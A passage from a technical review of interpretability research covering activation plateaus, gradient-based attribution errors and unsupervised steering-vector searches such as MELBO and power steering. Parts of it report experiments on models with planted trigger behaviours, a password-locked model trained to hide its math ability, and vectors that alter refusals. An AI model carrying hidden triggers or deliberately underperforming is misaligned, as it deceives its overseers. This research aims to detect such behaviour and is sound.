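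In another experiment, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned contrastive directions into random ones by tilting both directions in each of 40 pairs towards random perpendicular directions. They refitted the exponent at each step, and its median fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. This makes it less likely that the higher values come from some quirk of the fitting procedure.

The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. In Gemma, it held under changes to the layers, threshold, text source and token position, with straight pushes, and with cosine distance or KL divergence. Across all these variations, the mean was between 2.24 and 2.63 and the median between 2.11 and 2.50. The five other models were tested only on contrastive directions, so the evidence for SAE latents comes from Gemma alone.

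An exponent above 2 can also arise without any privileged directions. Suppose the layers respond linearly, but the downstream effects of two pushes partly cancel. If the cosine similarity between these effects is c, the even mixture must be 1/√(1 + c) times as long as a pure push to have the same effect. For c = −0.11 this factor is 1.06, the same as for an exponent of p = 2.4. Choosing pairs with little overlap at layer 2 doesn't prevent this, because their effects can still partly cancel downstream.

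Reversing one of the two directions would distinguish between the explanations. If the effects merely cancelled, the reversal would make them reinforce each other, and the mixture would break earlier than the pure directions. A true superellipse would bulge with or without the reversal. Mixing angles from 0° to 90° cover only one of these cases for each pair.

Cancellation is nevertheless unlikely to explain the whole result. It would have to occur in most of the 318 pairs to raise the median to 2.30. Which end of a concept such as gender or tense counts as positive is a matter of convention, so there is no obvious reason for the effects to cancel more often than they reinforce each other. The medians are a better guide than the means, because scatter in both directions pushes the mean upwards. For the even mixture, values of c = −0.3 and c = 0.3 give exponents of about 4.1 and 1.5, which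 average 2.8.

### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried their method on a small network whose features they did know. Dmitry Vaintrob had described it in January 2026. The network receives a list of feature values in which two are 1 and the rest are 0, with random noise added to all of them, and has to recover the clean list. It computes

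y = c_out · Eᵀ tanh³(c_in · E x)

The matrix E connects the features to 1,024 neurons and consists of random entries of 0, 1 and −1. There are 4, 8 or 16 times as many features as neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tuned only the two scale factors and the share of nonzero entries, and did not train the matrix.

The noise makes the task difficult. It has a variance of 0.03 per feature, so with 8,192 features the noise vector has a length of about 15.7, compared with 1.41 for the clean signal. The network can still do the task because tanh³ is very flat around zero, so an input of 0.2 gives an output of 0.008, while an input of 2 gives 0.90.

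When they perturbed the clean input along pairs of absent features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and was highest for the network with the most features per neuron. In one example with 8,192 features, perturbations left the plateau at a length of 4.1 to 4.3 along pure feature directions, 4.70 along their even mixture and 5.93 along random directions. Tilting the directions away from the true features lowered the exponent towards 2, as it had in Gemma.

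The toy model confirms that the method can detect error correction where it exists. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the researchers chose an activation function that suppresses small values and gave the network only two layers. They do not rely much on the exact exponents.

They use the toy model to argue that the exponent of 2.3 measured in real models is probably too low for the true features. When the tested directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features, the toy exponent fell from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6. Contrastive directions surely don't match the true features of a language model exactly either, so those features might have exponents well above 2.3. Error correction would then also be better than the calculation with 20,000 features suggests.

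This is possible, but the argument assumes that there are true features nearby with a higher exponent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for them in preliminary experiments by adjusting a direction until its exponent was as high as possible. They found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features, and tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient. They did not publish the details, so it's hard to tell whether the search failed for technical reasons or whether the exponent measures something other than whether a direction is a feature.

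### Other explanations for plateaus

A plateau alone is weak evidence for error correction, because a network could become robust to small changes for other reasons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that training may simply create broad regions in which similar activations lead to similar outputs. Digit classifiers fit this account, since Novak and colleagues found low sensitivity near training images in networks trained only to sort images into ten classes. That task requires a network to treat slightly different images of a 7 alike, whether or not it uses superposition.

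General robustness doesn't explain why contrastive directions differ from their mixtures. Something about directions that isolate a single concept seems to matter. Training might also teach a model to react to changes that occur in real text, such as a change of language, but this wouldn't explain the difference either, because PCA and random-difference directions also come from real text and their exponents are close to 2.

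A second explanation starts from the possibility that real activations lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists examples of curved structure, including loops for days of the week and months, and a smooth curve for years. If later layers move activations that are slightly off the surface back towards it, they create a plateau without a threshold for each feature.

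This account could also produce exponents above 2. A push along the gender direction might lead towards activations that real text produces, while an even mixture of gender and wealth might land between such activations and be pulled back for longer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that a return to the manifold would be broadly consistent with their observations. If the model has fixed linear features, the same directions should be sensitive everywhere, whereas on a curved surface the sensitive directions should change from place to place, because the directions that stay on the surface do. The median over 30 prompts hides such differences, but fitting the exponent separately for each prompt, or for prompts grouped by meaning, might reveal them.

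The experiments with artificial activations favour the manifold account, or at least count against a simple threshold for each feature. If SAE latents are features and the network only requires that few of them are active, any small selection with realistic strengths should have a plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues found that such selections in GPT-2 small resisted perturbation no longer than random points did. Error correction could still be right if the latents are not the true features, or if the correction also relies on which features usually occur together. In the second case, the two accounts are difficult to tell apart.

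Another possible explanation, which Heimersheim and Mendel raise as a caveat, is that a model may just behave oddly off distribution. But this explanation could fit almost any result, because it doesn't predict which activations should produce a large response and which a small one. The exponents are harder to explain this way than the original contrast between real and random activations, because the pure directions and their mixtures both lead away from the same real activations.

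### The dispute over superposition

Error correction was supposed to solve a problem caused by superposition. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's widely discussed essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* questioned some of the best-known evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped to establish that evidence.

Much of it came from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous one, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took such neurons as a sign that networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons to give each feature its own. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. He also withdraws the standard example of a circuit in superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. His reason is that no later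 neuron reads that combination.

Cammarata proposes instead that neurons acquire related meanings as they develop. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related ones. He cautions that these figures depend on the activation threshold and on how one defines a single job.

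Many critics object to that flexibility. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a survey of the reactions, points out that the 1.7 per cent of neurons judged interpretable in 2023 and the later figure of 90 per cent aren't directly comparable. The first figure came from GPT-2 XL. Cammarata's new estimate for that model is about 70 per cent of a sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026).

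Other studies support parts of the case for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE latents do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output rather than what makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

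Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the measured plateaus and exponents stay the same. Every neuron could also have a clear meaning while the residual stream is in superposition. Qwen2-0.5B has 24 layers with 4,864 MLP neurons each, or 116,736 in total, and all of them write to a stream of 896 dimensions. Their output directions can't all be perpendicular, since there are about 130 of them per dimension. Later layers that need to tell these contributions apart would still face interference, though there is less to tell apart if many neurons write nearly the same thing. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, for example when a network has no more features than dimensions but the feature directions don't line up with single neurons.

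The essay matters more for the theory behind the test, because Hänni and colleagues derive the need for error correction from networks that compute more features than they have neurons. If each neuron computes roughly one thing, that derivation is much weaker, and learned robustness or a return to the data manifold becomes a more plausible explanation for plateaus.

Treating neurons as the features would also conflict with the theory's assumption that few features are active at once. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied its sparsity test to 23 open models and found that the number of neurons needed for each token grows with model size, although their share falls. Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5 and 37.9 per cent of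 their neurons on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. A fifth of the neurons in Qwen2-0.5B would be about 23,000, far more than its 896 dimensions. With so many features active, a threshold like the one in the example with 20 active features would not work.

The superellipse test could help here because it can be applied to candidate directions from any source. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test the output directions of single neurons. If neurons are the model's real building blocks and the network protects them from interference, pairs of their output directions should have exponents above 2, and perhaps above the 2.3 of contrastive directions.

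## Why gradients are small on a plateau and what that breaks

The superellipse test needs many runs of the model for every pair of directions. Gradients take much less compute, because one forward and one backward pass give the slope of an output in every direction at once. Researchers therefore rely on them when they have thousands of components or directions to compare. But a gradient measures only the local slope, so on a plateau it makes a large change look as if it would barely affect the output.

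### One curve, several estimates

The function

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(x − 0.5)))

is a simple stand-in for an output that changes along the path between two prompts. It is flat near 0, rises steeply around 0.5 and is flat again near 1. Its slope is

s′(x) = 20 s(x)(1 − s(x))

which is about 0.0009 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 0.5. The table compares several ways of estimating how much s changes between x = 0 and x = 1.

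| Method | Change |
|---|---|
| Slope at 0 | 0.0009 |
| Slope and second derivative at 0 | 0.010 |
| Average of the slopes at 5 midpoints | 1.14 |
| Average of the slopes at 10 midpoints | 0.998 |
| True change | 0.9999 |

The estimate from the starting slope is about 1,100 times too small, and adding the second derivative still leaves it 100 times too small. Starting on the steep part makes the estimate too large. From x = 0.5, the slope predicts a change of 2.5 over the rest of the path, but the actual change is 0.5.

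Averaging works because some of the ten points fall on the steep part. If the 20 in the formula were 100, the boundary would be a fifth as wide, and the same ten points would give an estimate of only 0.13, although the true change would still be about 1. The number of gradients needed therefore depends on the width of the boundary, which is usually not known in advance.

### Attribution patching

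Activation patching measures the effect of a component exactly, but it needs a forward pass for each one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, since each neuron counts separately at each position. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces all these runs with one gradient:

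estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇L(a)

Here a is a component's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the other prompt, and L is a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the correct token. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component.

Researchers often patch only the components with the highest estimates directly. This reveals any estimate that was too high, but a component whose estimate was far too low is never patched, so false negatives are the more serious problem.

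Kramár and colleagues found that many false negatives came from attention. The attention head discussed earlier, whose score difference rises from −10 to 10, is an extreme case. Its weight on the second token follows the curve s(x) exactly, so an estimate based on the gradient at the starting point captures almost none of the switch. In the open model Pythia-12B, attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, and patching these often changed the attention weights a lot.

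Their remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only from that point on. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes, and it greatly reduced the number of false negatives.

An attribution can also be near zero outside a flat region, because a component may raise the output directly and lower it through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the estimated total much too small. To disrupt such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting attributions.

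Recomputing the attention weights corrects only the first nonlinear step after the patch, so it would not be enough for a plateau like those in GPT-2 Large, which build up over many layers and mainly through the MLPs. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the layers after the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature raised their errors to more than 750 per cent.

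The accuracy of a gradient estimate also depends on the size of the component being changed. Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching for heads and neurons but are less sure about whole layers, where a larger change may have a less linear effect. Plateau experiments usually replace the entire residual stream at one position near the start of the network, so their effects are probably among the hardest to estimate from a single gradient.

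### Averaging gradients along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which average the slopes between a baseline x′ and the actual input x. The attribution to coordinate i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that, for a differentiable function, the attributions from integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline input. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show how a gradient taken on a plateau can miss an input's effect. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient there would attribute none of that change to x. Integrated gradients instead average the slope along the path, which is 1 for the first half and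 0 for the second. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

Two forward passes would also give this total exactly. Integrated gradients are useful because they divide the total among many coordinates without a separate run for each one.

Circuit research looks for a small set of components and connections, called a circuit, that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each from a single gradient computation shared by all of them. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced EAP-IG in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It averages the gradients at five mixtures of the token embeddings of the two prompts being compared. In theory this takes five times as much computation as EAP, since all the connections share the same five gradient computations.

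They tested each circuit by replacing every activation outside it with the one from the other prompt. A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. But on a task in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to name the recipient, circuits built from direct patching soon scored above 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6. EAP-IG's estimates correlated better with the results of direct patching than EAP's did, but they were not consistently closer to them. These results therefore don't show that using five gradients solves the problem of flat regions.

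Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, looked at the gradient for one connection in the same task. It stayed close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path, as one would expect with two plateaus and a boundary between them. Their method, EAP-GP, replaces the straight path with one that follows the gradient. For circuits that kept 2.5 per cent of GPT-2 small's connections, they report:

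| Method | Faithfulness, names task | Time | Faithfulness, years task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

A flat stretch of the path doesn't distort an exact integral. It contributes little because the output changes little there, and its main drawback is that it uses up some of EAP-IG's five sample points. The EAP-GP paper attributes EAP-IG's weaker results to these stretches, but EAP-IG has another source of error. It moves the whole input along the path but multiplies the average gradient by a fixed difference in one activation, so the attributions of separate connections need not add up to the true change in the output. EAP-GP may do better because its path suits the task, and not only because it avoids flat regions.

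### How the methods compare since 2025

Gradient methods are still among the best for finding circuits. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to mask did best on *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five models.

Newer methods change the gradient itself. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace parts of it with other propagation rules and report a closer match to direct patching than attribution patching achieves, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, modify the backward pass to find circuits. When Zhang and Wang instead used this method to estimate the effects of single components, it was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

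Zhang and Wang themselves propose adding a second-order term. With δ = a′ − a and H for the matrix of second derivatives of L, the estimate becomes

∇L(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For large patches, the method splits the path into steps and corrects each step. The main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | Integrated gradients, ten points |
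|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the patch was too large for a second-order estimate. Five corrections and ten-point integrated gradients each need ten backward passes per component. They tied on seven of the nine tasks with smaller models, and the corrections did better on the other two. Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on the largest models, where they estimated it would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

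The errors on factual tasks remain large with every method. In theory, enough sample points should reduce the error of integrated gradients to zero. The error with ten points may remain large because the output changes within stretches too narrow for that many points to sample well, as in the steeper version of s(x), or because the estimates and the direct patches differ in some other way.

Correcting the estimate for a single component may not be worthwhile, because patching the component directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer, while even one correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes. The second-order term may be more useful as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide its absolute value by that of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score, and treat scores above about 0.3 as suspicious. For s(x) at x = 0 the score is 10, so this test would flag the estimate,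 even though the corrected value is still 100 times too small.

In Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Such a check can find attention heads whose effect is underestimated, such as one in GPT-2 that scored 1.32. Direct patching ranked this head 7th, but attribution patching ranked it 27th and underestimated its effect 4.4-fold.

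A few months later, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used direct patches to measure 256 of the 14,336 neurons in an MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B. Some of these neurons formed a representative sample, and the rest were those with the largest estimates. The researchers added the median error in the sample to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. The average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when they used the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. The method took one to two seconds per layer, and on 30 sets of prompts it also beat second-order corrections and integrated gradients at the settings they tested. The benefit over checking only the largest estimates held for Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

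The correction works because many errors on a prompt share the same sign. This suggests that flat gradients are not the main source of error for these neurons. A flat gradient makes both positive and negative effects look too close to zero, so its errors should have both signs.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains a model to produce attributions, finds that MLPs account for much of the disagreement between its rankings and those of existing methods. This is consistent with plateaus arising in the MLPs, but methods can disagree about MLPs for many other reasons. No published study appears to have compared attribution patching's errors on prompt pairs with and without plateaus, so the connection between plateaus and these errors in language models is an inference from the shape of the curves. Shinkle and Heimersheim's pairs in GPT-2 Large would be well suited to testing this connection.

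### When a small gradient still helps

The Jacobian norms in GPT-2 Large and the sloping L2 curves in GPT-2 small indicate that the gradient on a plateau is usually small but not zero. Estimates based on such a gradient can be too low for every effect and still rank the effects correctly.

Suppose the output follows s(x) in one direction, and in another direction the same curve has its boundary at 0.4 instead of 0.5. The starting slopes are 0.0009 and 0.0067. Both are far too small, but the slope is larger in the direction where the plateau ends sooner, so they rank the two directions correctly. The ranking fails if the boundaries differ in width. If the nearer boundary is also twice as steep, with 40 in the formula instead of 20, its starting slope falls to 0.0000045, about 200 times less than in the other direction.

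Attribution patching often ranks components by importance more accurately than it estimates the size of their effects. Kramár and colleagues found that it needed fewer forward passes to locate the most important components than every alternative they tried except their own improved version. On the names task in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found that its top 20 heads included 95 per cent of the top 20 from direct patching. These results cover heads and neurons, and there is no comparable test for directions in the residual stream when the activation is known to lie on a plateau.

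### Gradients that vanish for other reasons

"Vanishing gradient" usually refers to a problem in training. Training uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, which involves a product of the Jacobians of all later layers. If each of 20 layers halves the gradient, the gradient reaching the earliest weights is about a millionth of its original size, and those weights hardly learn. Residual connections reduce this problem because they add a path along which the gradient passes each layer unchanged.

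The gradient on a plateau is the derivative of an output with respect to an activation, with the network's weights fixed. It is related to the gradient used in training, which is taken with respect to the weights, because a weight affects the output only through activations. But training sums gradients over many tokens, so a flat region around one activation doesn't mean the network was hard to train.

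A gradient can also be zero because of how the researcher defines the objective. Let θ be a perturbation of an early activation, g(θ) the resulting activation in a later layer, and

f(θ) = ‖g(θ) − g(0)‖²

the squared distance from the unperturbed run. The gradient is

∇f(θ) = 2 J(θ)ᵀ (g(θ) − g(0))

where J is the Jacobian of g. At θ = 0 the bracket is zero, so the gradient is exactly zero. This happens in every network, including a linear one without any plateaus, because a squared distance can't fall below zero and θ = 0 is therefore a minimum.

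KL divergence from the unperturbed run also has zero gradient at that run. Hanna and colleagues point out that EAP can't use it, because EAP takes its only gradient there. EAP-IG can, because it uses gradients at mixed inputs, where they aren't zero.

The second derivative still contains information. Differentiating ∇f gives one term with JᵀJ and another that is multiplied by g(θ) − g(0). The second term disappears at θ = 0, which leaves

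∇²f(0) = 2 JᵀJ

so that, for small perturbations,

f(θ) ≈ θᵀJᵀJθ = ‖Jθ‖²

Suppose that J stretches one direction by 3 and a perpendicular direction by 1, and that their images are also perpendicular. The gradient of f is zero in both directions, but the second derivatives are 18 and 2. A step of 0.1 gives a squared distance of 0.09 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. In general, curvature is highest in the direction that J stretches most, its top singular vector. A search for sensitive directions that starts from a zero perturbation has no gradient to follow, but it can use this curvature or begin with a small random step.

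However, curvature at zero only describes how the output changes close to the base activation. Suppose that a push of length t moves the output by 0.1t along direction A, while the output follows s(t) along direction B. At t = 0, the second derivative of f, the squared distance the output moves, is 0.02 along A and about 0.0000016 along B, so A looks about 12,000 times as sensitive. But at t = 1, f is 0.01 along A and nearly 1 along B.

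## Searching for sensitive directions without labels

If a push of length t moves the output by 0.1t along direction A and by s(t) along direction B, which direction is more sensitive depends on t. At t = 0.3, A has the larger effect (0.03 compared with 0.018), but at t = 0.4, B does (0.12 compared with 0.04). A search for sensitive directions must therefore either choose a length in advance or assume that the directions with the largest effect near the base activation also have the largest effect farther out.

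Searches for sensitive directions need no labels, whereas contrastive methods require someone to pick a concept and write matched prompts. The searches can start from a single prompt, and they return the directions that change a later layer most. Someone then has to run the model with each direction to find out what it does.

### MELBO: the largest effect at a fixed length

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, choose the length first. Their method, called MELBO after the initials of the title, adds a vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer and compares the activations at a later layer with those of the unperturbed run. It maximizes

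Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖zᵢₜ(θ) − zᵢₜ(0)‖^p )^(1/q), subject to ‖θ‖ = R

where zᵢₜ(θ) is the later activation for prompt i at token position t, and R is the fixed length, or radius. With one prompt, p = 2 and q = 1, this is the sum of the squared L2 distances over all positions. A larger p gives more weight to the positions that change most.

The search starts from a random vector of length R and follows the gradient uphill, keeping the length at R. Different starting points can lead to different local maxima. In the example with A and B at R = 1, B is by far the better direction, but if the two effects are perpendicular, a search that starts within about 16° of A climbs to A. Mack and Turner treat having several maxima as an advantage, since each may correspond to a different behaviour. They often also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

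For most of the examples they tried, Mack and Turner found an intermediate R at which the model wrote fluent text that differed from its usual reply. One might expect a smaller R to do nothing and a larger R to produce gibberish. Random vectors had no such intermediate R, and at the values where the optimized vectors worked, they typically made the model rephrase its usual reply or changed nothing.

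This is unsurprising, because a random vector in so many dimensions barely moves the activation in the few directions that matter. Mack and Turner infer that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must point in a direction that later layers use. The same idea underlies sensitive directions in general. A reader of the post suggested that R should be just large enough to leave the activation plateau. That would explain why the best radius is intermediate, though nobody seems to have measured plateaus and MELBO's best radius in the same model.

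The best radius varies between models. Two other researchers tried a range of values on Llama-3.2-1B and found that completions were most varied at R = 0.75, close to the value they preferred after reading the completions. The output became repetitive at larger values. A later experiment used R = 7 for a Qwen model of similar size.

### Arithmetic and planted behaviours

The best-known test used Qwen-1.8B-Base and questions such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" The prompt included a solved example that gave only the final answer, so the model tended to guess a number immediately. It was right 11 per cent of the time. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on one such prompt, and seven of them made the model write out intermediate steps. One of the seven raised accuracy on questions with other numbers to 63 per cent.

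The model could evidently do the sums already, and the vector changed how it did them. Even with the vector, it first repeated the wrong answer, 80, on the training prompt and then worked out the right one, 99. The scoring only required a correct statement somewhere in the text, so it would have accepted such a reply.

Mack and Turner also tested whether the method could find behaviours they had planted. They trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to solve these problems normally, but to output a declaration of love for cheese if the first sum was 0+0 and a repeated hostile phrase if it was 0+1. They then trained 100 vectors for each model on a prompt that triggered neither response. Three vectors produced the hostile phrase and two the cheese response in the base model, compared with two and one in the chat model. So the method can find behaviour that a prompt doesn't trigger, but only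 a few of the vectors did so. It failed to find a subtler planted behaviour, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication whenever the first sum was 4+2.

Some vectors change how the model interprets a question. One made Qwen-14B-Chat interpret ambiguous questions as being about Minecraft. When asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model wrongly recommended raw fish. The unsteered model correctly answered bones when the question mentioned Minecraft, so the vector had also impaired the model's recall of facts about the game. Such searches can also find vectors that change whether a model refuses a request.

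### Deep causal transcoding: many directions at once

MELBO needs 100 to 1,000 optimization steps for each vector. In December 2024, Mack and Turner introduced deep causal transcoding, which learns hundreds of vectors together. Let Δ(θ) be the average change in a later layer when one adds θ at an earlier layer. The method approximates it by a network with a single hidden layer:

Δ(Rθ) ≈ Σₖ αₖ σ(vₖ · θ) uₖ

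Here θ has length 1, each vₖ is an input direction at the earlier layer, uₖ is the direction of the resulting change at the later layer, and αₖ is its strength. The vₖ serve as steering vectors. The method assumes that many behaviours depend on fairly simple switches, in which one early feature turns on one later feature ten or more layers later.

One could fit this network to the effects of random perturbations, but most random vectors would hardly overlap with any vₖ. Mack instead matches its derivatives at θ = 0 to those of the real model:

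L = Σₙ (1/n!) ‖Rⁿ T⁽ⁿ⁾ − T̂⁽ⁿ⁾‖²

T⁽ⁿ⁾ contains all nth derivatives of Δ, and T̂⁽ⁿ⁾ those of the approximation. The choice of σ determines which derivatives count.

With σ(x) = x, only the first derivative matters, and the vₖ are the right singular vectors of the Jacobian. These are always perpendicular to one another, so they cannot all match the model's own directions if those overlap. Suppose two equally strong features lie 60° apart and have perpendicular effects. The top singular vector then points halfway between them, 30° from each, and the next one points along their difference, so neither matches a feature.

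With σ(x) = x², the method decomposes the second derivatives instead. Under suitable conditions, this can recover overlapping directions, but it takes much more computation.

With σ(x) = exp(x) − 1, derivatives of every order contribute, and R sets their balance. The Jacobian dominates when R is small, and increasing R gives more weight to high-order terms, which are probably noisy. There is no need to compute the derivatives, because minimizing L with this σ is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of the terms uₖ · Δ(Rvₖ), with a penalty for pairs that resemble each other. Each Δ(Rvₖ) is the model's actual response to a perturbation of length R. With a single vector, this is approximately the MELBO objective.

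The equivalence holds only while R is small enough for the Taylor series of Δ to converge. For the curve s(t), the series around zero converges up to a length of about 0.52, just past the middle of the boundary. The training procedure can use a larger R because it takes gradients at the end of the push rather than at the base activation.

That procedure repeats three steps. It makes the vₖ perpendicular to one another, replaces every uₖ and vₖ with the gradient of uₖ · Δ(Rvₖ) with respect to that vector, and rescales them all to length 1. Because the replacement follows the first step, the final vₖ can be non-perpendicular. Around ten rounds are enough. For 512 vectors, ten rounds take 5,120 backward passes, not many more than the 4,096 needed to compute the full Jacobian of a model with 4,096-dimensional activations. On a 7-billion-parameter model with one prompt, the procedure took about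 30 seconds on one H100 GPU.

### Setting the radius by the failure of linearity

Mack chooses R by testing how well the Jacobian J predicts the response to random directions v of length 1. The prediction for a push of length R is R·Jv, so the part that it misses is

Δ(Rv) − R·Jv

For a tiny push, this error is close to zero. Mack raises R until the total squared error reaches a fixed value, 0.5 in all the experiments, and assumes that important directions become nonlinear at about the same length as random ones.

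That assumption is in some tension with the evidence that sensitive directions leave the plateau sooner than random ones. But the error probably makes R too long for sensitive directions rather than too short, and Mack judged that the vectors at this radius still produced fluent text. The rule failed in one model with unusual training, where the calibrated length had no meaningful effect and Mack had to quadruple it.

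To compare the three versions, Mack trained them on 2 to 16 prompts in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and scored each vector by how much it favoured one opening word of the reply over another. Mack then tested the vector that scored best on a validation set on 100 other prompts. The exponential version did best, followed by the quadratic, then the linear. A linear version that saves compute by calculating the Jacobian for only 32 random combinations of the later activations beat the one that uses the full Jacobian.

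Mack attributes the full version's weakness to its perpendicular directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version that needs less compute also has perpendicular steering vectors, and only its output directions can overlap.

The exponential version also recovered some hidden mathematical ability. Other researchers had trained Deepseek-Math-7B to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The model solved 65 per cent of the problems in a standard set with the password and 3 per cent without it. Mack trained 512 vectors on eight problems without the password, picked the one that did best on 32 more, and tested it on another 100. The model solved 23 per cent of these, which closed about a third of the gap.

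### Power steering: singular vectors by repeated multiplication

Ayyub (2026), in *Power Steering*, returned to the Jacobian and made the search cheap. The method looks only for its top right singular vectors, the directions in which a tiny push at one layer has the largest effect at a later one. It starts with a random vector v and repeats

v ← JᵀJv / ‖JᵀJv‖

Each round multiplies the part of v along a singular vector by the square of its singular value. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 1, the first part grows nine times as much as the second in each round, which gives a factor of 729 after three rounds. If they are 1.05 and 1, five rounds give a factor of only 1.6. Ayyub found that the singular values become nearly equal after about the fifth value, so the method can't separate the lower-ranked vectors cleanly.

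Automatic differentiation can compute JᵀJv without building J. Ayyub does this for a block of vectors at once, keeps them perpendicular to each other, and needs about five rounds. According to the post, this takes about as much compute as 15 forward passes per pair of layers, although its recipe lists one forward and three backward passes per round. Even if it takes somewhat more, searching every pair of layers in a model is feasible. For Qwen3-8B, finding 12 vectors per pair with one prompt took about half an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

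*An exploration of the J lens* applies the same decomposition to the Jacobian from a layer to the output logits, and describes the resulting vectors as the directions with the greatest local effect on the logits. Measuring at the output could miss a direction that affects the predictions only after a larger push.

Ayyub repeated the arithmetic experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model than the one in the MELBO test. The search covered all 378 pairs of layers. The best vector, which connected layers 7 and 25, raised accuracy from 6 to 90 per cent. Ayyub then tested it and a vector from layers 9 and 18 on other kinds of problem:

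| Task | Unsteered accuracy | Change in points, layers 7 to 25 | Change in points, layers 9 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompt | 7.5% | +72.5 | +75.0 |
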